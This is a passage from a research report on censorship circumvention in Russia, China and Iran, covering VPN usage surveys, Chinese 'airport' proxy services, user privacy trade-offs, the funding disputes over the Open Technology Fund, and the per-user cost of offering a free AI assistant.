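People may also hide their VPN use from a stranger on the phone or at the door, and 5 per cent of ACF's respondents declined to answer. A Levada poll about Telegram offers a rough check. According to Meduza's *49% of Russians still read Telegram channels despite blocking, Levada poll finds* (2026), 49 per cent of respondents said in late March, when Telegram was almost entirely blocked, that they read its channels at least once a week. That is a larger share than admitted to using a VPN in either national poll. Some may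 have used a proxy inside Telegram without thinking of it as a VPN, and others may have described their habits from before the block. Still, two in five adults seems a fair estimate of VPN use in Russia in spring 2026, and it is more likely too low than too high.

### Why Russia has so many more users

The gap between low single digits and two in five is too large for measurement errors to explain. Part of the explanation is the order in which the two states acted. China removed VPNs from its app stores and blocked most foreign platforms while domestic ones grew, whereas Russia first let foreign platforms become part of daily life. Kolomychenko writes that when systematic censorship began in 2012, Russian officials assumed few people would bother to get round it, and for a decade they were right. In 2022 the state blocked Instagram and Facebook but left YouTube and Telegram open, and people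 used those to teach each other how to install a VPN.

The timing of Levada's results supports this account. NDTV's *Two Phones And An App*, a Reuters report, gives Levada's share of VPN users as 23 per cent in 2022. The share was still 23 to 25 per cent in early 2024, judging from the increases reported for the following year by Levada and by Domańska and Chawryło, but it had reached 36 per cent by March 2025. Between early 2024 and March 2025, the state slowed YouTube, which had been the most popular platform in the country. The slowing of YouTube may therefore have brought in more lasting VPN users than the surge of 2022.

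Fear of punishment limits VPN use less than one might expect. Using a VPN is legal in Russia, though courts can treat it as an aggravating circumstance in other crimes. Levada found that 46 per cent of people who disapprove of Putin use a VPN, as do roughly a third of those who approve, so using one is a poor sign of dissent. Batke and Edelson describe serious punishment of ordinary users in China as extremely rare but arbitrary, which makes the risk hard to judge. In China outside Xinjiang, the difficulty of finding a working tool and the quality of domestic services probably limit use more than the police do.

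Domestic platforms have replaced foreign ones to a much greater extent in China. One user there told researchers they had set up a family chat with both parents on Signal, the encrypted messenger, but it didn't last because everyone else the family knew was on WeChat. The mother disliked censorship but had no strong enough reason to get around it.

Russian results vary by platform. By February 2025, YouTube's traffic had fallen by 80 per cent, but its monthly users had fallen only from 96 million to just under 90 million. Most people seem to have kept visiting but watched much less. The traffic figure may overstate the drop in viewing, since a video watched through a VPN can look like foreign viewing. VKontakte, the Russian social network, overtook YouTube with 92 million users. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) reports that Telegram lost only about 1.5 per cent of its users between the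 last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 and kept over 94 million, although the tightest blocking came only in April, after this period. People could find other entertaining videos more easily than they could replace their contacts and favourite channels on Telegram.

The state messenger Max shows that a domestic app's user count can be misleading. Its owner reported more than 85 million daily users in May 2026, after the authorities had pressed teachers, officials and students to install it. Yet in late 2025 fewer than 6 million people followed its channels, and most used it for voice calls, which the state had blocked on foreign messengers. Some Russians still use foreign apps and keep Max on a separate phone so that it can't spy on the rest of their lives.

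### Whether domestic chatbots could replace foreign ones

A foreign AI assistant lacks the creators that keep people on YouTube and the contacts that keep them on Telegram. If a domestic assistant writes an equally good cover letter, a user loses nothing by switching. Levada's director, Denis Volkov, said of Russians' online habits in general that for most people "what is readily available is quite sufficient". Domańska and Chawryło call domestic alternatives the weakest part of the Kremlin's internet strategy, and VK, the company behind VKontakte and Max, lost nearly 95 billion roubles (over $1 billion) in 2024. But a domestic assistant may be easier to build than a rival to YouTube, because a Russian company can download and adapt a Chinese open-weight model, while VK has no comparable way to obtain YouTube's creators. For everyday tasks, Russians could therefore switch to domestic chatbots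 faster than they switched to domestic video and messaging services.

The same lack of ties makes it easy to use a foreign assistant alongside a domestic one. Nobody needs a relative's agreement to open a second chatbot, whereas the Chinese family needed its friends and relatives to leave WeChat too. Someone could draft reports with the domestic assistant and take the questions it refuses to a foreign one, much as Russians split their activities between two phones.

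Russia and China differ most in how many people have a way to reach a blocked foreign AI assistant. One man in Moscow told The Moscow Times that he used to switch on a VPN occasionally, for blocked social media or ChatGPT. Since Telegram stopped working in February 2026, he has left it on except when using state-controlled apps. In April, large online shops began refusing customers with a VPN switched on, and traffic to Wildberries, Russia's equivalent of Amazon, fell by 10 per cent. Digital Budget, the consultancy that measured the drop, noted that many users would rather give up a purchase than turn off the VPN. People who leave a VPN on can get past the state's block on a foreign assistant with almost no extra effort, though the provider may still refuse them. In China, at most a few per cent of internet users can reach an assistant that requires a VPN, although each per cent is more than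 10 million people.

They would also have to know that the domestic assistant was leaving something out. A blocked website fails to load, so the user at least learns that something is missing. Even so, about a fifth of Chinese internet users in a 2015 survey didn't know that sites such as Google were inaccessible. A chatbot can omit a fact and still give a fluent and otherwise correct answer, so substitution by chatbots may be harder to notice than substitution by apps.

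Older people are probably the easiest users for a domestic assistant to win. In March 2025 the Levada Center found that using AI as a search engine was more common among people aged 55 and over (35 per cent) and pensioners (43 per cent). These are presumably percentages of AI users. In Levada's VPN survey, 84 per cent of older respondents didn't use a VPN, while 62 per cent of those under 24 did. So a pensioner who asks an assistant about the news is probably using one that the state permits.

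User counts for DeepSeek in China or Yandex's Alice in Russia wouldn't show how far domestic tools have replaced foreign ones, for the same reason that Max's 85 million doesn't. It would be more useful to know how many of those users also open a foreign assistant, and what they ask it. Komin's early figures from the Telegram block suggest who might keep using a blocked service. Independent news outlets lost 12 to 16 per cent of their Telegram traffic, while pro-government channels lost as much as 40 per cent. Official pressure to move to Max may explain some of the difference, but it also makes sense that people who can get the same news elsewhere would leave first.

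If foreign assistants follow this pattern, they will lose people who want help with homework and keep those who want answers that a domestic assistant won't give. Under the blocking inequality, this makes the service easier to block, because blocking it would no longer disrupt the homework use that the censor permits.

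## Surveys and interviews: how users and providers choose

Surveys can show why people pick one tool over another and what they give up to get it, which usage counts don't. For *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people who regularly get past the Great Firewall. They also bought subscriptions from 35 "airports", which are underground proxy services, and tested what customers receive.

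### What people want from a tool

The survey ran from October 2024 to January 2025. Of the respondents, 55 per cent used airports and 55 per cent ran a proxy on their own server. People could name several methods, so at least one in ten used both. Other methods were much less common, with Cloudflare's Warp app at 15.5 per cent.

When the researchers asked why people used their current tools, 64 per cent chose stability, 41 per cent speed and 37 per cent cost. Airport users chose cost (48 per cent) more often than speed (35 per cent). People who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month, compared with $4.60 for those who ran their own servers.

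The respondents were unusually skilled, as the share running their own servers suggests. A trusted group in the circumvention community posted the survey on X, on Telegram and on a GitHub forum about censorship. X and Telegram are blocked in China, so many respondents needed a working tool before they could see the survey. Habib and colleagues don't expect this recruitment method to have favored airports. That seems right when comparing airports with self-hosting, since the GitHub forum attracts people who run servers. But the survey mostly missed people who struggle with a free app or have given up, and they may care more about price and easy setup.

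Safety was not among the listed answers, and only 62 respondents (3.7 per cent) wrote it in. That figure surely understates how many cared about safety, because most people choose from the answers a survey lists. An open question about difficulties was a fairer test because it had no such list. Of the 806 people who answered it, 180 mentioned instability, 163 configuration and 150 poor availability, while 55 distrusted airport operators and 47 feared that the authorities would catch them or the operator. If nobody raised both of these last two worries, about one in eight of those who answered mentioned one of them.

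*Bridging Barriers* (Xue, Ablove and colleagues, 2024) found a similar order of priorities in interviews with 24 users, 16 from Russia and 8 from China. Twenty named reliability as their main problem. Fourteen had started using circumvention tools for practical reasons or entertainment, such as reaching GitHub for work or applying to a foreign college. Seven gave political reasons or a belief in free access to information. Many of the users came from university mailing lists so, like those in the previous study, they were younger and better educated than most.

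Younger users also have practical reasons to use VPNs. After Russia blocked the gaming platform Roblox, a teenager told The Moscow Times that everyone at school had one.

### How people find one

Among the airport customers Habib and colleagues surveyed, 62 per cent had found their service through an internet search, 53 per cent through Telegram and 25 per cent through friends or family. In Xue and colleagues' interviews, 19 of the 24 users mentioned word of mouth. Airports advertise in public Telegram channels, the largest of which had more than 82,000 members. Habib and colleagues recruited people who already used such channels, which probably explains the difference.

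Seventeen of the airport survey's respondents complained that they had to get past the firewall before they could buy a circumvention tool. Eleven users in Xue and colleagues' study solved this problem by using one tool to find another. One used a "free shady VPN" from a Chinese app store to search for something more reliable. Another paid an anonymous person on WeChat for an account and didn't know whether the service had a name.

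In Russia, people often get a VPN from someone they know. In August 2026, the research groups RKS Global and Witness Research Centre published a study based on three focus groups, an interview with the head of user support at Amnezia VPN, and the researchers' observation of users. *VPN как коммунальный платёж* ("VPN as a utility bill") (Antipov, 2026) reports that participants downloaded free VPNs from the top of the app-store results, but relied on friends, or on organisations and bloggers they trusted, for a paid one. Once several devices depended on one account, they avoided changing provider.

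Participants also shared keys with their families and set up VPNs for older relatives. In some cases, someone with technical skills ran a server for acquaintances and their families, who helped pay for it. According to TechRadar's *Kremlin's war on the global web* (2026), some of these cooperatives connect dozens of people. The focus groups can show that such arrangements exist, but not how common they are.

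Community-run networks may be safe only as long as the censor doesn't bother with small servers. TechRadar suggests that they are far harder for the state to disrupt, and they do attract less attention than a famous brand. Blocking one also cuts off only a few dozen people. But they usually stay at one address, and dozens of users could easily produce 30 connections in a day, about as many as Wails and colleagues' detection method needed to identify a server.

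### What an airport sells

An airport customer pays on a website and receives a link that loads a list of servers into a separate app. The customer's traffic usually goes first to a server inside China and then to one abroad. In Habib and colleagues' sample, 92 per cent of the entry servers were in mainland China. Operators reportedly connect the two servers with leased private lines, though the researchers couldn't confirm this from outside. With this setup, the customer connects to a domestic server, and the operator does the hard job of getting traffic across the border. If the firewall blocks the foreign server, the operator can replace it without the customer changing anything.

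For a week in April 2025, the researchers used rented servers in three Chinese cities to download a 50-megabyte file every hour, both through each airport and directly. In Beijing, the median speed was 132 megabits per second through an airport and 64 directly. In the slowest hour of the day, speeds fell to 72 through an airport and 7 directly. But 15 per cent of the airport measurements were below 1 megabit per second, mostly because of a few bad services. The researchers also tested mainly the faster servers on each list and downloaded only from Cloudflare, so a customer at home might see lower speeds.

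A chatbot needs little of this capacity. Its users would notice the wait before a reply begins, but the airports added only about 0.1 seconds to that wait, which was 0.8 seconds on a direct connection.

In August 2025, the researchers tested which foreign services customers could reach from Beijing through 15 "airports" (paid proxy services) and eight better-known tools. Five of the eight better-known tools didn't work at all.

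| Tool | Worked from Beijing | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 airports | All 15 | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Lantern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| nthLink | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mullvad VPN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Psiphon, Orbot (Tor for phones), NordVPN, Proton VPN, ExpressVPN | No | – | – | – |

For AI services, the airports did no better than the three well-known tools that worked. But some airports reached Netflix and Disney+, which none of the other tools did. The test checked only whether a service was available at the customer's apparent location. Someone who gets that far may still need a foreign phone number or bank card to open an account.

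The airports in this test were chosen partly because they had survived, yet only 15 of the original 35 were still accessible by late August, less than five months after the speed tests. The market as a whole is much sturdier. Habib and colleagues found 3,431 active airport websites, though several may belong to the same business, and people in the community put the number of operators at several hundred. Two open-source packages, v2board and sspanel, power 95 per cent of the sites and give new sellers a ready-made shop with accounts, billing and data limits. The open-source code spreads among sellers, and most customers never need to see it.

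Both users and providers told Xue and colleagues that popularity attracts blocking, which may explain why the famous tools failed and so many obscure ones worked. One provider serving China believed the censor could shut down every provider but deliberately leaves a gap. This is only one provider's impression, but it fits Roberts's view that a state can tolerate some circumvention as long as few people bother to use it.

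### When a tool stops working

Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) describes technically skilled Russians who keep several VPNs installed and may still find that none works on a given day. Airport customers keep backups too. Many airports discount annual plans, but customers know the operator may disappear before the year is over.

Users don't usually wait for a repair. Eleven of the users in Xue and colleagues' study moved from one service to the next, and only one mentioned contacting a provider for help. One provider took a month to get around a block and found that its former users wouldn't come back because they assumed the tool had stopped working for good. Another ran more than 3,000 servers and still lost many users when China began blocking random-looking traffic in 2021. In the earlier model of how tools spread, a tool's useful life can therefore end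 at its first long failure, even if engineers later fix it.

Participants in the Russian focus groups said they would give up circumvention only if the state lifted the blocks or made using a VPN a crime. However, these were people who had continued to use circumvention tools. Meduza (2026) reported in July that the number of VPN users was falling as many became frustrated with unstable connections. Antipov also describes some people who switched to services that need no VPN because they were tired of connection problems and had to stay reachable, for example for work.

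To repair a tool, its makers need to know what is happening on networks inside the country. Xue and colleagues interviewed 12 organisations, including Psiphon, Proton VPN and Jigsaw, which makes Outline. Together they served more than 100 million people a month, but seven said that a lack of feedback slowed their repairs. This is partly because of their own privacy rules, since a provider that collects no data on its users' traffic can't easily see where connections fail. One service returns the same timeout whether it has revoked a user's key or the network is failing, because a clearer message might help a censor probing the server.

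Providers also thought that academic researchers were working on the wrong problems. Universities reward new ideas, such as hiding traffic inside voice chats or online games, more than making existing tools easier to use. One provider compared this to solving "a problem you don't experience or understand". Tschantz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the history of blocking. The providers wanted help with more ordinary problems, such as getting the software safely to new users and keeping in touch with them during a block. Habib and colleagues suggest that securing the software airports already run may do more good than building another platform abroad.

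### What users hand over

Most airports take payment through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which the government monitors and which have the customer's identity on record. One payment page was made to look like a liquor and tobacco shop. This may disguise the operator's income, but the payment is still linked to the customer's name.

The operator may keep records as well. Some airports show customers a log of their attempts to visit forbidden sites, with the time, the server and the rule they broke. Hackers have stolen customer data from several airports that used v2board. Because many sellers share the same code, one flaw can expose the customers of hundreds of sellers. A provider told Xue and colleagues that some competitors ask customers for identity documents so they have something to offer the police if they get into trouble.

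Airports also censor. Habib and colleagues tried 368 websites through 15 airports and found that 198 were blocked by at least one. The researchers had picked sites that airports seemed likely to block, so this result doesn't measure how much of the web customers lose. The counts by category imply that the average airport blocked roughly one in nine of the test sites. Twelve airports blocked sites connected with Falun Gong, the banned spiritual movement, and nine blocked news outlets. Three blocked the Tor Project's website, perhaps because Tor is a free competitor.

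Some operators probably block some sites to look less threatening to the authorities. One provider in Xue and colleagues' study suspected its rivals of this. Others seem to share the state's views, and one had suspended customers for visiting sites it considered unpatriotic. Habib and colleagues suggest that many customers put up with the blocking because they mainly want foreign entertainment and AI tools. A customer who pays to get past the firewall may therefore be able to use ChatGPT every day but not open Radio Free Asia.

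The Moscow Times (2025) warned of another danger, that fraudsters can clone the apps of legitimate VPNs. Real providers make this easier by releasing near-copies of their own apps. Free VPN Planet had at least five, with names such as France VPN and Mexico VPN, so users can't easily tell from an unfamiliar name whether an app is fake. A talk at FOSDEM (2026), a conference for open-source developers, quoted a 2024 warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that many VPN providers have questionable security and privacy policies. One provider told Xue and colleagues that people install almost anything that connects, even if their antivirus software flags it.

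This evidence shows several ways users can lose their data, but not how often this happens. A useful study would take the tools people find first, such as the top free results in a Russian app store, and record what data each one collects and where it sends that data.

### Why privacy comes second

Most users in these studies chose a tool that worked and thought about privacy afterwards, if at all. Xue and colleagues call this "access over trust". Antipov reports that most of the Russian participants said they were indifferent to cybersecurity, although they knew some of the theory. Users may put access first for several reasons, and a developer would have to respond differently to each.

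Users have more trouble judging a VPN's privacy than its reliability. They find out within a minute whether it connects, but may never find out whether it keeps logs. Providers told Xue and colleagues that they earned trust mainly because their VPNs worked well. But reliability is poor evidence of honesty, since a VPN run by the police could also be reliable.

Some users have weighed the risk and judged it small. One said they didn't trust their tool at all, but used it only to read banned sources and would post something sensitive only from abroad. Others feel they have no choice. One user reasoned that since they had to use the VPN, they had to trust it.

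Other users think they already have privacy. Some expected their tools to make them anonymous or hide their reading from the police, while providers said they put access first. These users care about privacy, but they wouldn't look for a more private tool because they don't know they need one.

People sometimes go to a lot of trouble to protect their privacy. One practice that came up in the Russian study was running the state messenger Max inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the app away from the rest of the device. TechCentral's *How Russians juggle VPNs to outwit the Kremlin* (2026) reports that even loyal officials switch between phones to stay private online. These methods take more work than choosing a better VPN. People probably make the effort because they know whom they are guarding against and can see how the protection works, since an app on one phone can't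 read what is on another.

A second phone can also be convenient, even for someone who doesn't mind being watched, because it can hold the apps that refuse VPN users. The Straits Times's *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who switches off her VPN to buy a train ticket, since the railway's website refuses VPN users, and picks up another phone to read clients' messages. Such refusals may become more common. RKS Global's *Russian Apps Search for VPNs* (2026) found that 22 of 30 popular Android apps detected a VPN, and 19 of them reported it to their servers.

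### Privacy in a tool that people want for other reasons

A developer who sells an AI assistant mainly on privacy is asking people to choose it for a quality they can't check and any competitor can claim. Payment records also give little reason to think privacy would sell. Airport customers pay, and 48 per cent of Russian VPN users in a Russian Field poll that Antipov cites had a paid service, but they are paying for access. None of these studies measured whether they would pay extra for privacy.

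Privacy also matters more for an assistant than for a VPN. A VPN operator usually can't see what a customer reads or writes on an encrypted site, but an ordinary AI company receives the user's question, and people often explain why they are asking. The user who read banned sources through an untrusted tool but wouldn't post through it had a sensible rule, but it doesn't work for a chatbot, where even someone who only wants to read has to write something first. A person who brings their VPN habits to a chatbot will reveal much more, and may reveal it to a reseller who keeps the prompts.

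This is a good reason to make privacy the default, so that it also protects people who would never ask for it. Some circumvention providers already do this. One looks up a user's rough location from their internet address, then discards the address. Providers that charge for their service keep payment records separate from usage records. A private assistant could likewise protect every conversation, without offering a less private mode.

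The default has to keep the tool fast and reliable, because users leave tools that aren't. A company that can't read conversations, like a VPN provider that keeps no logs, will also be slower to notice that its service has failed on one mobile network or that its answers in Persian have got worse. It could count failed connections by country and network without recording the text, and let users choose to send a report. Some users Xue and colleagues interviewed wanted a way to send logs to providers. A model on the user's own device avoids failed connections, but its developer would learn even less about bad answers.

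If customers buy a private assistant through Alipay, the state can identify them from the payment without reading their conversations. A free version would avoid this. Including the assistant in a subscription that people already buy would too, because it would add no new payment to the record.

Relatives who share an ordinary chatbot account can read each other's conversations, whereas sharing a VPN key reveals little about what each person does. A teenager might mind relatives reading their chats more than a company logging them. For assistants to spread through families as VPNs do in Russia, one subscription should give each person a separate, locked history.

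People who set up tools for others may be the best audience for an argument about privacy. They often know enough to judge it, and one of them may choose for dozens of relatives and friends. That person could also run an open-weight model on the group's server, which would avoid both the foreign provider's geoblock and its logs. But whoever controls an ordinary server can read what passes through it. A woman asking about leaving her husband may prefer to use a company in California than a server his brother runs.

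## Budgets and grant records: who pays, and what happens when they stop

People who use a free VPN don't pay for its servers, so the money or bandwidth can come from government grants, paying subscribers, donors and volunteers, or a company's other business. A crisis can multiply the amount needed within weeks. CEPA reports that Russians downloaded the 50 leading VPN apps 5 to 6 million times a year in 2020 and 2021, and 63 million times in 2022. Many of those downloads were probably backups, but even a tool whose use only tripled needed about three times the capacity.

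### Four ways to pay for a tool

Psiphon, which has more than 37 million monthly users, has used government grants to serve people who started using it during a crisis. The Open Technology Fund's *FY 2022 Annual Report*, which covers work done in 2023, lists a grant of $3,089,202 for Psiphon's extra users in Russia and Iran. Under this model, each new user adds costs but no income. The tool's operator has to ask for more money or limit the service, and the officials who approve grants can delay or refuse them.

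Tools funded by subscriptions can handle a surge in users much better, because new customers pay for the servers they use. Mullvad VPN, one of the few well-known tools that still worked from Beijing in 2025, has no free version, and customers who use only Chinese "airports" (paid proxy services) pay a median of $2.80 a month. But subscriptions depend on users being able to pay, so they can't replace grants in Iran. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Iran's internet goes dark as US agencies spar on VPN funding* (2026), a Bloomberg report, US sanctions prevent Iranians from paying for the VPNs that the fund supports.

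Snowflake gets most of its bandwidth from volunteers, so no single official or company can withdraw it all at once. But volunteers don't arrive as fast as users. After the 2022 protests in Iran, the number of Snowflake users there rose fivefold and the number of volunteer proxies by about 40 per cent, according to the fund. If all Snowflake's users had been in Iran, each proxy would have served about 3.6 times as many people as before. Snowflake also still relies on grants. The fund supported that expansion and separately paid the Tor Project $69,912 for emergency work in Iran.

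The VPN company TunnelBear is an example of cross-subsidy. It sells subscriptions and has also run a programme of free bandwidth for people in restrictive countries. A company's managers can end such a programme at any time, and a surge in free users gives them a reason to, because it raises costs without raising subscription revenue. Cloudflare's free Warp app has a larger business behind it, but its users also depend on the company's goodwill.

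### One fund's growing share of the work

The Open Technology Fund started in 2012 as a programme of Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, and became an independent non-profit in 2019. Congress funds it through the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which also oversees Voice of America. Its budget grew from $27 million in the 2022 fiscal year to $43.5 million by 2025.

OTF's reach grew faster than its budget. USAGM's April 2024 statement *OTF increases funding for circumvention tools to support 46 million monthly users* reports that the tools OTF supports grew from 9 million monthly users in 2021 to 40 million in 2024. The State Department had contributed $17.7 million to set up the Surge and Sustain Fund, which pays for large tools to serve more users. In 2023 the fund gave Lantern $2,987,755 and nthLink $2,581,042. Together with Psiphon's grant, these total about $8.7 million.

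The arrangement had already broken down once, in 2020, when Michael Pack, the new head of USAGM, dismissed the leaders of the Open Technology Fund and froze its money. According to the fund's *OTF Annual Report FY 2019 2020* (2023), the agency withheld $19,181,790 for eight months, and the fund had to stop work on 49 of its 60 projects. An appeals court soon barred Pack from replacing the fund's leaders, but that didn't release the money.

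### The 2025 cuts and the lawsuit

In January 2025 President Trump halted foreign aid pending a review. By mid-February the administration had stopped funding nearly all US government work on democracy, human rights and press freedom abroad (Michigan Public, 2025). In March USAGM ended the Open Technology Fund's grant, citing new priorities after an executive order. The dates below come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*.

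| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | USAGM ends the fund's grant |
| 20 March 2025 | The fund sues |
| 27 March 2025 | USAGM withdraws the termination, then pays for March |
| April to June 2025 | USAGM withholds about $2.1 million in monthly operating money |
| 20 June 2025 | Judge Royce Lamberth orders USAGM to pay |
| 25 November 2025 | Lamberth orders USAGM to release programme money |
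| 26 January 2026 | USAGM appeals |
| 26 March 2026 | Lamberth rules for the fund on the whole case |
| 15 April 2026 | The appeal ends after both sides agree to drop it |
| 24 July 2026 | Both sides tell the court that the fund has received its 2025 money |

The November order concerned nearly $20 million, due by 1 December (Bloomberg Government, *Open Technology Fund Succeeds in Bid for US Agency's Payments*, 2025). Under the March ruling, the fund was entitled to $43.5 million (Bloomberg Government, *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency*, 2026).

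The fund won all three rulings but didn't receive the last of its money for the fiscal year ending in September 2025 until July 2026. Money that arrives ten months late can't pay for this month's servers, so the rulings protected the fund better than they protected the people using its tools. The administration had tried to shut the fund down, but it was still operating, and its ability to make grants depended on when the agency paid. illuminem's summary of a Washington Post report incorrectly stated that the administration had shut it down.

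The fund had an unusually strong case because Congress had named it as a grantee in a statute and given it specific functions, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted in its November order. A small developer whose grant came from a general State Department programme probably had a much weaker claim.

The cuts also affected OONI, which measures censorship. It had received a significant part of its budget from US grants and contracts, and warned that it might not be able to continue. Without its measurements, tool makers would take longer to find out what a censor had changed.

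### Ten million dollars for Iran

On 8 January 2026, Iran cut off the internet during mass protests. As connections slowly started to return at the end of the month, demand for VPNs reached 25 million users, more than a quarter of the population. The Open Technology Fund had money to support only 7.5 million users in Iran. In mid-February its president, Laura Cunningham, warned that it might have to end VPN access for millions of people the following week.

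The State Department had found $10 million to close the gap, according to Zack Cooper, who chairs the fund's board. Since 2022 such money had gone from the department to USAGM and then to the fund, usually within two weeks. Kari Lake, who was running USAGM, wrote on 5 February that sending the money this way would take months, and proposed that the fund draw on its own budget instead. Republican senators Lindsey Graham and James Lankford replied that her proposal was "not viable" because it would take money from VPN support in China, Cuba and Russia. Lake maintained that help was on the way.

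In a letter published as the Office of Senator James Lankford's *Internet Freedom in Iran* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic senators noted that a 2024 law had already authorised $15 million a year for the fund's work on Iran in 2025 and 2026. But authorising money only permits Congress to provide it. Congress still has to appropriate the money, and an agency has to pay it out.

The sum was small by government standards. At the fund's estimate of 7 cents per user per month, the extra 17.5 million people would cost about $1.2 million a month, so $10 million would cover them for eight months. Drawing on an inspector general's findings, Newhouse (2026) reports in *Cut first, measure later* that by October 2026 the government was spending $3.2 million every two weeks on paid leave for employees who had received layoff notices the year before. At that rate, it would spend $10 million on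 leave in just over six weeks.

Timing mattered more than the amount. TechRadar's *Millions of Iranians could lose access to VPNs* describes traffic in February as recovering but still heavily restricted, conditions in which extra VPN capacity can help. Iran's long shutdown began on 28 February, after which VPNs were useless to most people. The officials had been arguing during the few weeks when the money could have helped most.

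### Whether the parent agency will survive

The administration plans to abolish USAGM, but hadn't done so by November 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes the budget plans in its testimony to Congress, *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund*. For 2026, the administration requested $153 million to close the agency in an orderly way. For 2027, it proposed moving the work to a new $238 million State Department account, which the secretary of state could distribute without having to keep any particular grantee's funding at its past level.

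Courts have reversed some of the dismantling. In March 2026 Lamberth ruled that Lake had been ineligible to serve as the agency's acting head, then ordered more than 1,000 Voice of America employees back to work, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In November a federal appeals court also ruled that the firing of Voice of America's director was illegal (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules*, 2026).

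The proposed account could be a bigger threat to the fund than the 2025 cuts were. The fund won in court because the law entitled it to a specific sum. If Congress accepts the 2027 proposal as written, a future secretary of state could legally give the fund much less, so a lawsuit would be harder to win.

### Reach, waste and suspicion

Supporters of the funding cite the number of people it reaches. The fund credits its grants with keeping about 26 million additional users online in Iran, and found that traffic to US-funded Persian news services rose at the same time. These figures come from the fund itself and the tools it funds. The 26 million is close to the sum of Psiphon's 17.7 million users in Iran and Lantern's 8.5 million, so anyone who used both was probably counted twice. The figure also doesn't measure what people read, and in the studies of Chinese users, most people wanted entertainment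 and social media.

The senators' letter calls Iranians' continued access during the June 2025 conflict with Israel "decisive", because videos from inside the country contradicted the state's account. Its evidence is a newspaper opinion piece. The videos may well have mattered, but nobody has measured how much.

The strongest argument that the fund wastes money comes from its own accounts. The three big VPN grants took up about a third of its $27 million budget for 2022. Someone who wants the most users per dollar could ask why it also spent $903,515 on a project that included gatherings for some 800 digital-rights defenders. In an ordinary month of 2025, the fund needed $655,508 for payroll and critical expenses, which over a year comes to about 18 per cent of its budget. Some of those staff review grants and run services for tool makers, so not all of this is overhead. Still, the U.S. Code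 requires the fund to keep administrative costs to a minimum, and it is reasonable to ask whether 18 per cent meets that requirement.

Spending everything on the largest tools would also be risky. In 2020 the fund's supporters feared that the government would move its money to a few commercial VPNs. OONI's *Save Internet Freedom* (2020) argued that this would harm the researchers and developers those tools depend on, and that people can't trust technology unless its code is open. OONI had an interest in the outcome, but the accounts support part of its argument. After China blocked many protocols in 2021, nthLink added new ones with the help of a grant of just $30,600, which a budget that paid only for users would not have included. The fund credits this work with keeping the tool effective in China.

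The Foundation for American Innovation supports reorganising USAGM but wants Congress to protect the Open Technology Fund as one of the agency's better programmes. In *Supporting the Open Technology Fund*, Hogg had asked Congress on the foundation's behalf to give the fund $60 million for 2026.

Dependence on one government is harder to defend. DGAP's *Trump's Reshuffling of US Foreign Aid Endangers Internet Freedom* describes US aid as a pillar of support for groups that resist blocking and shutdowns. When the aid stopped, developers, trainers and researchers lost funding at once. Article 19's *Targeted* (2026), based partly on 64 interviews, found that the cuts weakened efforts to defend an open internet worldwide. Article 19 isn't neutral, since it received the $903,515 grant, but OONI's account of its own losses supports the same conclusion.

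The money can also make users suspicious. Access Now, a digital-rights group, argued in the 2020 dispute that the fund must both be and look independent of the US government. Washington politics makes this difficult. The senators' letter calls the Iranian people the most powerful source of pressure on the Islamic Republic, and Lake described the VPN money as delivering "President Trump's priorities". Such arguments may win votes in Congress, but they also help Tehran portray anyone with an American-funded VPN as a tool of its enemy.

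Publishing an app's code reduces this suspicion somewhat, because outsiders can check what the app does, though not what its operator records on the server. An AI assistant would face more suspicion than a VPN, which delivers pages that other people wrote. The assistant writes its own text, so users could reasonably wonder whether the government paying for it had influenced its answers.

### Raising money from a crowd

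After the cuts, the Tor Project and a group called Funding the Commons launched a cryptocurrency campaign for ten internet-freedom projects, including OONI. Donors could give to a project or to a shared pool, which the organisers divided by quadratic funding, a method that rewards the number of donors more than the amount they give. The standard formula adds the square roots of a project's donations and squares the total. A project with a hundred $1 donors scores 10,000, while a project with one $100 donor scores 100, so the first gets a hundred times as much from the pool. One person with a hundred fake accounts could get the same result, so organisers need a way to check that donors are real.

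TechRadar's *Forget big donors* reports that the campaign raised more than $200,000. A share of that could pay for important work by a small team. But at 7 cents per user per month, the whole amount would cover the cost of serving Iran's 25 million VPN users for less than four days. The campaign also relied on four cryptocurrency organisations for its initial matching money, so it spread the dependence on large donors without ending it.

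### What a free AI assistant would cost

The 7 cents can be compared with the published grants. Spread over 12 months and Psiphon's 37 million users, its grant comes to

$3,089,202 ÷ (37,000,000 × 12) ≈ $0.007,

or 0.7 cents per user per month. Counting only the 22.6 million or so users in Russia and Iran that the grant was meant for, it comes to 1.1 cents. NthLink's grant works out at 2.7 cents for each of its 8 million users. A $200,000 grant for FreeBrowser, a browser that gets past blocking, comes to 4.2 cents for each of its 400,000 users in Turkmenistan. These results are probably too low, because the user counts may be peaks and a grant may cover only some of a tool's costs. The fund's 7 cents is the safer figure, although it too may be the cost of adding a user to a tool that already exists, rather than the full cost of running one.

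Now suppose that someone asks an AI assistant 20 questions a day. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If each question and answer together use 1,500 tokens, the person uses

20 × 1,500 × 30 = 900,000 tokens a month.

To match the VPN's 7 cents, the assistant would have to cost less than 8 cents per million tokens. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, in July 2024, it charged 15 cents per million tokens of input and 60 cents per million of output. If a third of the tokens were input, serving this person would have cost about 40 cents a month. Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the table gives a range of prices, each an average across input and output.

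| Average price per million tokens | Cost per user per month | Compared with a VPN user | People the fund's $43.5 million could serve for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | $0.07 | About the same | 50 million |
| $0.45 (GPT-4o mini in 2024) | $0.41 | 6 times | 9 million |
| $1 | $0.90 | 13 times | 4 million |
| $5 | $4.50 | 64 times | 800,000 |

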